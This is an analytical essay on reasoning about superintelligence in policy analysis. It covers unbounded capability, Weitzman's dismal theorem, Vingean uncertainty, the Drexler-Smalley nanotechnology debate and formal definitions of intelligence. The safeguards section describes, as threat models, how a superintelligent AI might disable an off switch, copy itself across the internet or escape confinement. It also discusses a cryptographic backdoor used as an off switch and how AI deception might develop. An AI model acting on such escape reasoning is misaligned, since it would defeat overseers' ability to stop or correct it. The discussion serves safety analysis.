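# Superintelligence and policy analysis: reasoning about capabilities that nobody can yet describe

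## Why a capability without limits defeats ordinary policy analysis

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on the subject distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is about as capable as a person on most cognitive tasks, but they disagree about where the threshold for superintelligence lies.

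Policy analysis means comparing courses of action by their likely effects. An analyst needs a list of options, the possible effects of each, probabilities for those effects, and values to weigh them by. For example, a town council deciding whether to raise its flood wall can choose among a few heights. Engineers know roughly how high the river has risen before, and insurers can put a price on the houses. Much of this analysis will be wrong in detail, but it is manageable because the river can carry only so much water.

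In a policy analysis, superintelligence is an actor whose abilities determine what every option would achieve. Problems arise when the analyst gives that actor an *unbounded capability*, an ability assumed without any stated limit on what it can achieve. Few people set out to make this assumption. They tend to reach it through a series of plausible steps that is about sixty years old.

### Good's machine and Vinge's wall

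The statistician I. J. Good (1966) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His definition sets a minimum level of ability, above that of the cleverest person, but no maximum, and he gave no point at which the redesigning would stop.

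In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called its arrival a singularity, a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Part of his evidence was that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations ended in something unknowable. Vinge had met this problem himself. In an account reproduced in *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the AI safety website Arbital, he describes proposing a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down on the grounds that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

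If nothing could be predicted about the world after superintelligence, policy analysis would be impossible, because nobody can compare options whose effects are unknown. But Vinge does make predictions about that world in the same paper, including that human extinction is possible, that the new minds will exchange information much faster than speech allows, and that some notions of ethics might still apply. He generally based his predictions on something he thought would stay fixed, such as competition between nations or the advantage of thinking faster.

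An analyst who drops every fixed point runs into three separate difficulties. They are easy to run together, and they need different remedies.

### The stakes swamp the calculation

Suppose a policy costs $10 billion and would lower the chance of some catastrophe. Dividing the cost by the loss the catastrophe would cause gives the *break-even probability*, the smallest reduction in the catastrophe's probability that would justify the cost. The table also includes a $1 trillion policy for comparison.

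| Size of the loss | Break-even reduction, $10 billion policy | Break-even reduction, $1 trillion policy |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 percentage point | 100 percentage points |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.001 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Unbounded | any reduction at all | any reduction at all |

In the top row, the calculation is somewhat useful. An analyst can ask whether the cheaper policy really reduces the risk of catastrophe by a full percentage point, and the expensive one is plainly a bad deal unless the catastrophe is otherwise certain. In the middle row, the arithmetic still holds but depends on a quantity that nobody can measure. An error of 0.001 percentage points in the estimated effect, or a small chance that the policy backfires, is enough to reverse the conclusion about the cheaper policy. In the bottom row, cost no longer affects the result. Neither does effectiveness,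 because one percent of an infinite loss and one billionth of an infinite loss are both infinite. The two policies come out equally good, along with every other policy that helps even slightly.

Some people do reason with figures close to those in the middle row. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then spending a year at OpenAI on the theory of AI safety, described one example to the podcast host Daniel Filan (2023). By Aaronson's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone, thinks that raising humanity's chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% is as worth doing as if both numbers were much larger. That gain is the break-even figure for a $10 billion policy against a $1,000 trillion loss. The view is not irrational if the stakes are as described, but it gives an analyst no way to tell a good policy from a useless one whose supporters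 claim it raises the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point.

So far, only the potential harm from building superintelligence has been treated as unbounded. Delay could also do unbounded harm if Irving John Good was right. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good* includes his claim that "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." On that view, the harm from delay is of the same order as the harm from a disaster.

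Suppose a policy of delay lowers the probability of the catastrophe and the probability of the great benefit by one percentage point each. If L is the loss and B is the benefit, the policy's net value, leaving aside its cost, is 0.01 × L − 0.01 × B. This is easy to calculate when L and B are finite. If both grow without limit, the net value rises toward plus infinity when L is always twice B, falls toward minus infinity when B is always twice L, and stays at zero when the two are always equal. "Infinity minus infinity" therefore has no answer unless we know how the two infinities compare. Assuming unlimited capability does not determine this, so advocates of delay and advocates of haste can each choose the ratio that supports their position.

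### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economics has a rigorous version of this problem. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) introduced the "dismal theorem", which states roughly that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from unlikely catastrophes has no upper bound, however small their probability.

One of the conditions concerns how quickly probabilities shrink as outcomes get worse. Analysts have to estimate the structural parameters of the climate system from limited evidence. Weitzman showed that this uncertainty fattens the tail of the probability distribution, which means that probabilities fall too slowly as outcomes become more extreme. The tail stays fat even after the analyst updates on the data by Bayes' rule.

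What counts as "too slowly" depends on the other condition, risk aversion. Let *c* be a society's future consumption as a fraction of today's. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth *c*^(−η) to that society, where η measures its aversion to risk. With η = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to a society that has lost half its consumption, 100 times as much to one that has lost nine-tenths, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99%. Each further tenfold fall multiplies the value by 100. The average value of a dollar over all possible futures is therefore finite only if each further tenfold fall eventually becomes more than 100 times less likely than the one before it.

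A bell curve of known width over the logarithm of consumption passes that test easily. But an analyst who has to estimate the width from a finite sample gets, on standard assumptions, a Student's *t* distribution, whose tail thins so slowly that each further tenfold fall in consumption becomes almost as likely as the last. The average E[*c*^(−η)] is then infinite, so in the model the society should give up any amount of consumption today to secure one more unit in the future.

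William Nordhaus (2010), the other leading figure in climate economics, granted that cost-benefit analysis cannot be applied where the theorem holds. But he argued that it holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion, and he set out to examine how widely those conditions apply. The algebra shows that the result depends heavily on them. If consumption can never fall below 1% of today's level, the value of an extra dollar is at most 10,000 times its present value, rather than infinite. If the floor is one millionth of today's level, the maximum is a trillion times. Both answers are finite, but the second is 100 million times the first because the analyst chose a different floor.

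Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of Nordhaus's objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, and in a later symposium Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. It seems right to apply the result to superintelligence in the same spirit, though the problem there is if anything worse. Climate scientists can use temperature records to argue about the tail, but no record exists for a machine of unlimited ability, so the choice of a cap on the loss almost determines the conclusion.

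### Every safeguard fails by assumption

Capping the loss would fix the arithmetic, but the analyst still could not say what any safeguard achieves. The simplest safeguard is an off switch. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson went through the standard reply, which is that an AI smarter than you will have thought of anything you can think of. On this view, it will have disabled the switch or copied itself across the internet, even if you tried to keep it offline.

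The same reply applies whether the safeguard is an off switch, a sealed computer, a panel of human inspectors, or a second AI guarding the first. Aaronson has called it a "fully general counterargument" because anyone can use it to reject a proposal without examining the proposal. It may still be true, just as a beginner playing a grandmaster would be right to think that every opening loses. But an analyst who accepts it must score every safeguard at zero, and so has no way to compare them. Aaronson told Filan that if humans have as much hope of controlling the machine as orangutans have of controlling humans, then "the futility of the exercise" was among the starting postulates. He likened the older literature on the subject to theology, and said he did not mean it derisively.

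Assuming the opposite would be just as unhelpful. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) deliberately states its theses without hedges, and the last is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, meaning one that does not pursue the goals its makers intended. Anyone who simply assumed this would judge every safeguard adequate instead of inadequate.

Some of Vinge's arguments against safeguards have more content than this. He held that physical confinement is impractical, and asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One week for the captors would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who Vinge thought would surely find some "helpful advice" that led to release. Because the argument specifies the prisoner's advantage, a critic can question whether more time to think would be enough. It may not help a prisoner who has no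 information about the lock, or whose captors never act on advice. Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less able, so competition would favour machines without them. Analysts know how to study that claim, because it concerns the behaviour of buyers and governments.

Aaronson's own proposal shows what an analyst must assume to get a figure other than zero. Cryptographers have shown how to plant a backdoor, or hidden trigger, in a small neural network so that nobody can detect it without solving a problem believed to be intractable. Aaronson suggested using one as an off switch. A machine might suspect the backdoor was there but be unable to remove it without rebuilding itself from scratch. The scheme depends on a *bounding assumption*, a limit on capability that an analyst adopts to compare options. Here the assumption is that even a superintelligence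 cannot solve certain mathematical problems quickly. Given this assumption, critics can raise specific objections. The proof covers shallow networks, and extending it to deep ones was an open problem when Aaronson spoke. The people who hold the key are also a weak point, and Aaronson imagined a film plot in which robots torture them for it.

He also assumes another limit, which matters more to his general outlook. In the interview with Filan, he said he expects the ability to deceive to develop gradually, as other abilities have, so that clumsy attempts come first and people can learn from them. If the change were abrupt, he would tend to agree with Yudkowsky that the problem sounds impossible. Much of their disagreement is therefore about pace, which evidence can inform.

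### The list of threats never closes

An engineer who certifies a bridge has a long list of possible failures to check, but can reasonably stop at some point because steel and concrete have known properties. An unbounded capability offers no such stopping point. Aaronson's lecture includes the field's stock example, a machine put in charge of a paperclip factory that works out how to turn the whole solar system into paperclips. Its owners could forbid that outcome, but Aaronson asks how many more prohibitions they would have to think of.

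Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. Establishing that such an agent is safe would require ruling out every route to disaster, including those nobody has imagined, whereas one plausible route is enough to establish a danger. A year of testing that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because an unlimited adversary could have hidden what the testers were looking for. This problem remains even if the potential loss is modest and most safeguards work, because it concerns what an analyst can conclude from looking for dangers.

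Yudkowsky's own illustration offers a way out, at least in principle. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play. In the wider world, the same novice can easily contain it, knowing that it will not reach out and upset the board. The novice can rule this out by knowing what the program is connected to, without learning anything about its cleverness.

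### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

A serious counterargument begins with the claim that ignorance of a stronger agent's methods is not much of an obstacle. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a trip in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Before getting into the car, the passenger can predict that they will arrive, even though he cannot predict a single turn.

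Arbital develops the point with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, or they could have played as well as it did, but they knew that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make next, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The observer has the same forecast for each player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, whereas a strange move by Deep Blue probably has a strength the observer has missed. The observer therefore knows something about the result that is not contained in any forecast of the moves.

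The name for this state of mind is *Vingean uncertainty*, and Arbital is explicit that it rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. If the argument holds, "nobody can say how it would win" is no reason to think it would not. The row of zeros beside the safeguards becomes a forecast, perhaps a correct one. Nor does the forecast make all policy pointless. It condemns measures that pit people against a finished superintelligence. Measures that act earlier, such as a ban or a delay, pit people against other people, and an analyst can compare those in the ordinary way. (Vinge thought a ban would merely ensure that somebody else got there first, but that too is a prediction about people.)

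A passenger who trusts a skilled friend to drive them to the airport also assumes that a road leads there and that there is enough time. With forty miles to go and five minutes until the gate closes, even the best driver in the world will miss the flight. In chess, both sides start with equal forces, and people can measure how large a head start the weaker side would need. Nobody has drawn up a comparable starting position for a contest between a machine and a civilisation. Arbital allows an exception for domains simple and closed enough that people already know the best play. At noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child will draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Vingean uncertainty therefore supports a forecast that the stronger agent will achieve whatever is achievable, but policy disputes are usually about what is achievable.

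### Deep uncertainty, limits and ceilings

This leaves analysts in *deep uncertainty*, meaning they cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities, or the model that links actions to outcomes. A roulette wheel involves no deep uncertainty, and the town's river involves only a little. With superintelligence, all three elements are in dispute: whether humanity could survive an unaligned system, how likely such a system is, and whether dangerous abilities would arrive suddenly or gradually.

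One response is to make a best guess anyway and calculate with it. *Should you go with your best guess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against this when the available information doesn't warrant a definite probability, and recommends leaving the belief indeterminate. But if the information supports only a range for a policy's effect, from 0.01 percentage points of harm to 0.01 points of help, that range includes the break-even table's figure of 0.001 points, and the calculation doesn't settle whether the policy is worthwhile. There are methods for choosing among policies in such conditions, but they also need some account of what the actors can do.

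The idea that capability is unbounded is open to challenge. The technology writer Kevin Kelly lists "Intelligence can be expanded without limit" among the assumptions behind predictions of superintelligence, and rejects it. *The Problem*, an essay that warns of catastrophe, says that strong AI systems should be expected to "fall well outside the human capability range." These claims are compatible, because a system can be far more capable than any person and still be unable to do most of what people fear or hope it will do. An analyst needs to know which tasks such a system could do.

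Two kinds of bound could help with that. A *limit* is something no system could exceed, however intelligent, such as the speed of light. No system can get a signal to the Moon in less than about 1.3 seconds. A *ceiling* is the best performance any system could reach on a given task with the information and resources available. Before a fair coin is tossed, even the most intelligent forecaster cannot expect to call it correctly more than half the time. If the forecaster also has a high-speed camera trained on the coin in the air, the ceiling rises, although the laws of physics are the same.

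Limits are hard to contest, but most lie so far above anything people do that they seldom help an analyst choose between policies. A ceiling may be low enough to matter, but somebody has to establish it for each task, and a system can raise it by acquiring better data, more hardware or human accomplices.

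## Nanotechnology: an earlier policy debate about a machine nobody had built

A ceiling on capability helps an analyst only if somebody can establish it, and people have tried to establish one before for a machine that did not exist. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described the *molecular assembler*, a device that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, reports that Drexler expected it to bring absolute precision without pollution, something close to immortality, and the colonisation of the solar system. Drexler thought somebody was bound to build assemblers eventually, and he warned that "replicating assemblers and thinking machines" threatened life on Earth.

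### Grey goo

An assembler that can build almost anything can also build another assembler. The science writer Philip Ball explains that people feared a few rogue machines would keep doubling and soon become a swarm that takes living things apart for raw material. Drexler imagined that the swarm might look like "grey goo". Ball mentions an estimate that it could consume all life on Earth in three or four hours.

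That estimate assumes machines that copy themselves roughly ten times as fast as bacteria and never run short of energy or the right atoms. All living things together weigh something like two trillion tonnes. A single machine as heavy as a small virus would need about 110 doublings to reach that weight, so to do so in the estimated time, each machine would have to copy itself every two minutes or so. The bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions. At that rate one cell's descendants would outweigh the rest of life in under a day and a half, but they run out of food first.

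The danger reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired*. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002, and in 2003 the journalist Roger Highfield complained that Prince Charles had taken up the alarm. In Washington the promise seems to have counted for more than the danger, though both depended on whether an assembler could exist. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that lawmakers discussing nanotechnology's industrial potential had Drexler's machines in mind rather than stain-free trousers, which were closer to what the industry could sell.

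### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, argued that nanobots could not be built. He wanted a large national research effort in nanotechnology and believed talk of its dangers threatened public support. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his September 2001 article in *Scientific American*, set out his argument. Its subtitle was a question about how soon such robots would appear, followed by "The simple answer is never."

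Several atoms around the site of a chemical reaction move at once. Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that an assembler would have to control each of them, which would take many tiny fingers working in a space about a billionth of a metre across. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they could not all fit. His "sticky fingers" objection was that a finger would bond to the atom it was carrying and often fail to release it in the right place. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley's conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers."

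Drexler replied in a 2003 open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. He said his designs had never included such fingers. He proposed to position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms need only their bonds to hold them in place. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that build proteins) do precise chemistry without fingers, so the lack of room for fingers could not rule out precise chemistry in general.

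Smalley accepted the point about enzymes, but argued that an assembler that works like an enzyme needs water, so it cannot make anything unstable in water. It could make materials like wood, flesh and bone, but not steel, copper or silicon crystals, and therefore not a radio or a laser. An assembler that works without water, he argued, would depend on a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries." He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones.

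Drexler replied that his design used neither enzymes nor water. He described a desktop factory in which conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together, with no living cells or roaming robots. Molecules in a liquid meet at random, so many of them react in unwanted ways. A machine that keeps them apart until the right moment would prevent most of those encounters. He treated errors and worn-out parts as ordinary engineering problems that designers solve with spare capacity. By his calculations, suitably chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If the conditions gave the wrong product, engineers would have to change them or make something else.

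Smalley's last letter focused on that final admission. He wrote that a robot arm that pushes two molecules together will get a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot guide all of them along it. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children. He had recently read 30 essays by Houston school students, and nearly half of the students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible.

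### Why the proof did not settle the matter

The argument about fingers, if correct, rules out only one design. Smalley more or less acknowledged this when he wrote that, out of "the infinity of all conceivable ideas for self-assemblers", he and Drexler now agreed that this one would never work. He could not rule out the rest one by one, because the list of possible designs, like the list of threats from an unlimited adversary, has no end. He needed an obstacle that every design would meet, and his best candidate was the need for water.

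By the final letter he also granted that mechanical positioning produces reactions, and argued only that few of them would be reliable. Experiments would have to determine how few. A small number of reliable reactions might still be enough for a useful factory, but probably not for a machine that copies itself, because it would have to make every one of its own parts.

Drexler hadn't proved his case either, and neither he nor Smalley had an experiment that the other would have had to accept. Drexler pointed out that his technical book, *Nanosystems*, had withstood a decade of scrutiny, and The New Atlantis agreed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. That is some evidence in his favor, but the same is true of many machines that will never be built. Smalley's reasoning was no better when he took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a sign that Drexler secretly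 agreed with him.

Six months later, Drexler dropped self-replicating machines from his proposal but kept the factory. He and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replication. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the press release for the paper, still describes runaway replicators as possible under the laws of physics. But Drexler explained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* that nobody has an incentive to do the difficult engineering a runaway replicator would require.

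This bound is weaker than Smalley's but more useful for policy, because it depends on what builders want, which an analyst can investigate without first settling a dispute in chemistry. It does not cover somebody who wants the destruction for its own sake. Drexler had raised deliberate abuse in 2003, as a reason for the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously. He wrote that in a competitive world, failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to unilateral disarmament.

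### What the official reviews recommended

The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology in 2003. At a workshop that autumn, described in the Royal Society's *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003), many participants thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. Some of the experts were more worried about nanotubes and other nanoparticles, which might harm human health in unpredictable ways.

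The two academies published their final report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, in July 2004. They judged self-replicating machines to be too far in the future to concern regulators. They focused on particles that companies were already making, and their advice on these did not depend on whether Drexler or Smalley was right. They recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if they had already approved it in bulk. They also called for a research centre to study toxicity, and advised avoiding the release of manufactured nanoparticles into the environment as far as possible until more was known.

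In 2003, the US Congress passed a law requiring a review of whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together without anything placing them, could manufacture materials and devices. The National Research Council's review, *A Matter of Size* (2006), found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices. The committee also chose to consider the broader question of whether anyone could build complex systems from molecules with molecular precision.

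That is harder partly because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of a flaw grows with the number of parts. If each part goes wrong once in a thousand times, an object with 1,000 parts comes out perfect about 37% of the time, and an object with 10,000 parts about once in 22,000 attempts. Living cells and factories sort and correct as they go, so this limit applies only to simple self-assembly.

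The committee also mentioned evidence that weakens one side of Smalley's dilemma, the claim that molecular machinery like the cell's can work only in water. Engineers can sometimes adapt biological molecules to conditions far outside the cell, and the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment at all. This evidence falls far short of showing that an assembler would work.

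The National Research Council declined to rule either way on Drexler's proposals. The technical arguments used accepted science, but almost nobody had demonstrated the key ideas in a laboratory. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." It compared the proposals to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket and to current studies of space elevators.

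The committee recommended funding investigators who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory. Drexler's supporters took this as encouragement, as the title of the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* suggests. Their reading is fair, if a little generous, since the committee had also said that the existing arguments did not yet amount to a research plan. An official deciding in 2006 whether to prepare for assemblers would not have found an answer in the report, but the experiments it recommended were a reasonable way to get one.

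### If and then

By this time, ethicists were discussing the problems that a world of assemblers and enhanced humans would face. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, objected to much of this discussion in *If and Then* (2007). A writer would say that *if* molecular manufacturing becomes achievable within 20 to 50 years, *then* society must prepare for an age of global abundance. Nordmann objected that such sentences make the preparation seem urgent without giving any reason to expect the technology.

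Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". In his most extreme example, a writer starts from the reasonable thought that if people could cure ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. The writer then concludes that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder.

He thought that two mistakes made the slide easier. One was confusing what the laws of nature allow (physical possibility) with what people can build (technical possibility). Drexler's calculations could establish at most physical possibility. The other was shifting the burden of proof, so that sceptics have to show that a technology will *not* arrive. In Nordmann's view, the slide does practical harm because ethical concern is a scarce resource, and people who devote it to incredible futures have less left for developments already under way.

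Nordmann accepted some reasoning about the future, and gave global warming as an example of doing it properly. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. The National Research Council's committee had been similarly careful. It estimated that factories would work at atomic scale in about 40 years if the smallest features on computer chips kept halving every five years, then immediately gave reasons why the trend might stop.

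The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the issue of speculation was a distraction. She argued that if ethicists refused to consider scenarios that seemed too speculative, they would leave scientific progress without guidance and have to give up some of the most important projects in ethics. She thought they should focus on doing the most to promote what is valuable. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a bad enough outcome is worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely.

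Roache is right that a low probability alone is not a good reason to ignore a problem. Suppose one problem will certainly do 1 unit of harm, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing 10,000 units. The expected harm from the second is 10 units, so it deserves more attention, provided that attention would do as much good there. But an unbounded harm would dominate this calculation too, so her rule needs a cap on the harm and at least a rough probability. Much of Nordmann's complaint was that writers had not estimated the probability. He also has a strong case for doubting that attention would do any good, because it's hard to name anything useful that an ethicist could have done about assemblers in 2007.

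Armin Grunwald, who has also written on the ethics of nanotechnology, takes a position between the two. He accepts speculation about future technologies as long as the people speculating are clear about what kind of knowledge they have, but he does not think it counts as applied ethics. The dispute has since moved into medicine. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) warns again that unrealistic scenarios can do harm by diverting attention. In *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* (2023), however, Johnson and Romanis worry that demanding practical impact from all bioethics would unduly restrict speculative work.

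### Forty years without an assembler

Nobody has built a molecular assembler, and the regulations that followed the debate were about particles. Since 2013, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to write "nano" beside any nanoscale ingredient, and since 2020 EU chemicals law has set specific information requirements for nanoforms. Both rules are in the spirit of the 2004 report. Policymakers could regulate particles because toxicologists could test them on cells and animals, and regulators already had powers over chemicals.

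The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, raised nanoparticle toxicity and runaway replication, or grey goo, in the same briefing. The more dramatic threat of grey goo may have brought some attention to toxicity, though that would be hard to show.

None of this means that Smalley was right about the chemistry. The lack of a machine is evidence that one is impossible only to the extent that people have seriously tried to build it. Drexler said in 2003 that uncoordinated science projects would never produce one, and no government has mounted the coordinated effort he asked for. Even so, the most confident forecasts have done badly. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to combat poverty and clean up the environment.

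In 1943, forty years after Tsiolkovsky's paper on rockets, nothing was in orbit, and a sceptic could have wrongly concluded that nothing ever would be. The first satellite flew in 1957. But nobody has built a space elevator, which the National Research Council mentioned in the same sentence as rockets. We would expect to see forty years without a working machine whether or not the technology is feasible.

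Nordmann's judgments about what was incredible have a mixed record too. He criticised the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants. According to the minutes, patients had gone from transmitting 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. In 2023, Stanford researchers reported an implant that turned a woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. That result was late and well short of the target, but much closer to it than Nordmann's scepticism would have led readers to expect. It does not refute his specific doubt that machines would read thoughts, because the implant decodes attempts to move the mouth.

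Nordmann also criticised the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written in 2006 that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. In Nordmann's view, Bostrom was inferring this merely from the lack of proof that such machines were impossible. His criticism of the inference was fair, but the subject turned out to deserve attention.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

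The analogy needs care mainly because AI systems already exist and are improving. The 2006 committee found assemblers hard to evaluate because there was so little to test. Evaluators can test an AI system this year and its successor next year, so they can do at least part of what Nordmann asked for and examine the "if" before moving to the "then". They cannot do all of it, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence, just as nobody has built an assembler, and tests of today's systems don't show where the improvement will stop.

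Drexler's argument from incentives does not apply to AI either. Nobody would profit from a runaway replicator, but companies compete to build more capable AI, and their customers pay for each improvement.

Grey goo would also be a simpler threat to analyze than superintelligence. Its danger comes from copying itself quickly, and an analyst can ask how fast it would do so and what it would use for fuel. People who fear superintelligence mostly worry that it would find a way around whatever the defenders do, which leaves an analyst with fewer fixed assumptions. Some of them also expect it to invent the assembler, in which case the unresolved argument between Drexler and Smalley becomes part of the argument about AI.

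Regulators risked little by waiting in 2006, because no laboratory was close to building an assembler and they could work on nanoparticles in the meantime. Waiting is riskier with AI, because developers may deploy a more capable system while evaluators are still studying the last one.

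## Google DeepMind's definition of superintelligence

Evaluators can test each new AI system as it appears, but they need a way to tell when one counts as superintelligent. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds" human thinking in almost every field that people care about. This definition excludes a chess program, which excels in only one domain, but it doesn't specify how large the margin must be, which humans to compare against, or what tools those humans may use.

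In *Position* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced "levels of AGI", which grade systems on how well they perform compared with people and on whether their abilities are narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, lists some of the principles behind the levels. Systems are graded on what they can do, regardless of how they do it. A system can count without being deployed, because legal or safety concerns might prevent deployment. There are six levels, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises the top two. A "Virtuoso" system performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, as Deep Blue did at chess, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody.

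Outperforming every individual is a lower bar than it sounds, because people do their hardest work in organisations. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026 and since revised, therefore compare superintelligence with groups. They use three terms:

- **AGI** is a system roughly as intelligent as a single person, which they take to mean median human performance on most cognitive tasks.
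- **ASI** is a system that exceeds what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks of human interest. A system that only matches experts across the board falls between AGI and ASI.
- **Universal AI** is the theoretical maximum, which no real system can reach.

The paper leaves the first two definitions fairly loose because it treats intelligence as a continuum. It models that continuum with a formula that two of its fourteen authors, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published nineteen years earlier.

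### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed dozens of psychologists' and other experts' attempts to define intelligence and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then wrote this as a sum over environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), for every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far. A person pressing buttons counts.
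- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, that answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print it.
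- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on any intelligence test.

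A toy version with three environments shows how the score behaves. Two are adapted from Legg and Hutter's examples. In "alternation", the agent gets a reward of 2^(−k) in round *k* if its action differs from its previous one, so the total for perfect play is 1/2. In "slide", resting at the bottom of a playground slide in round *k* gives 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round, and sliding down in round *k* gives 2^(−k). An agent that always rests gets 1/16 in total, and one that climbs at every chance gets 1/3. The third environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for a win. The program lengths are invented, and real ones would be longer.

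| | Alternation | Slide | Chess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program length | 3 bits | 5 bits | 12 bits | |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/4,096 | |
| Reward to chess specialist | 0 | 1/16 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Reward to short-sighted learner | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Reward to planner | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.073 |

The chess specialist never loses at chess but repeats the same action in every other environment. The planner loses every game of chess but scores about 33 times as high, because it does well in the simple environments that receive most of the weight in the score. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

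### The best possible agent

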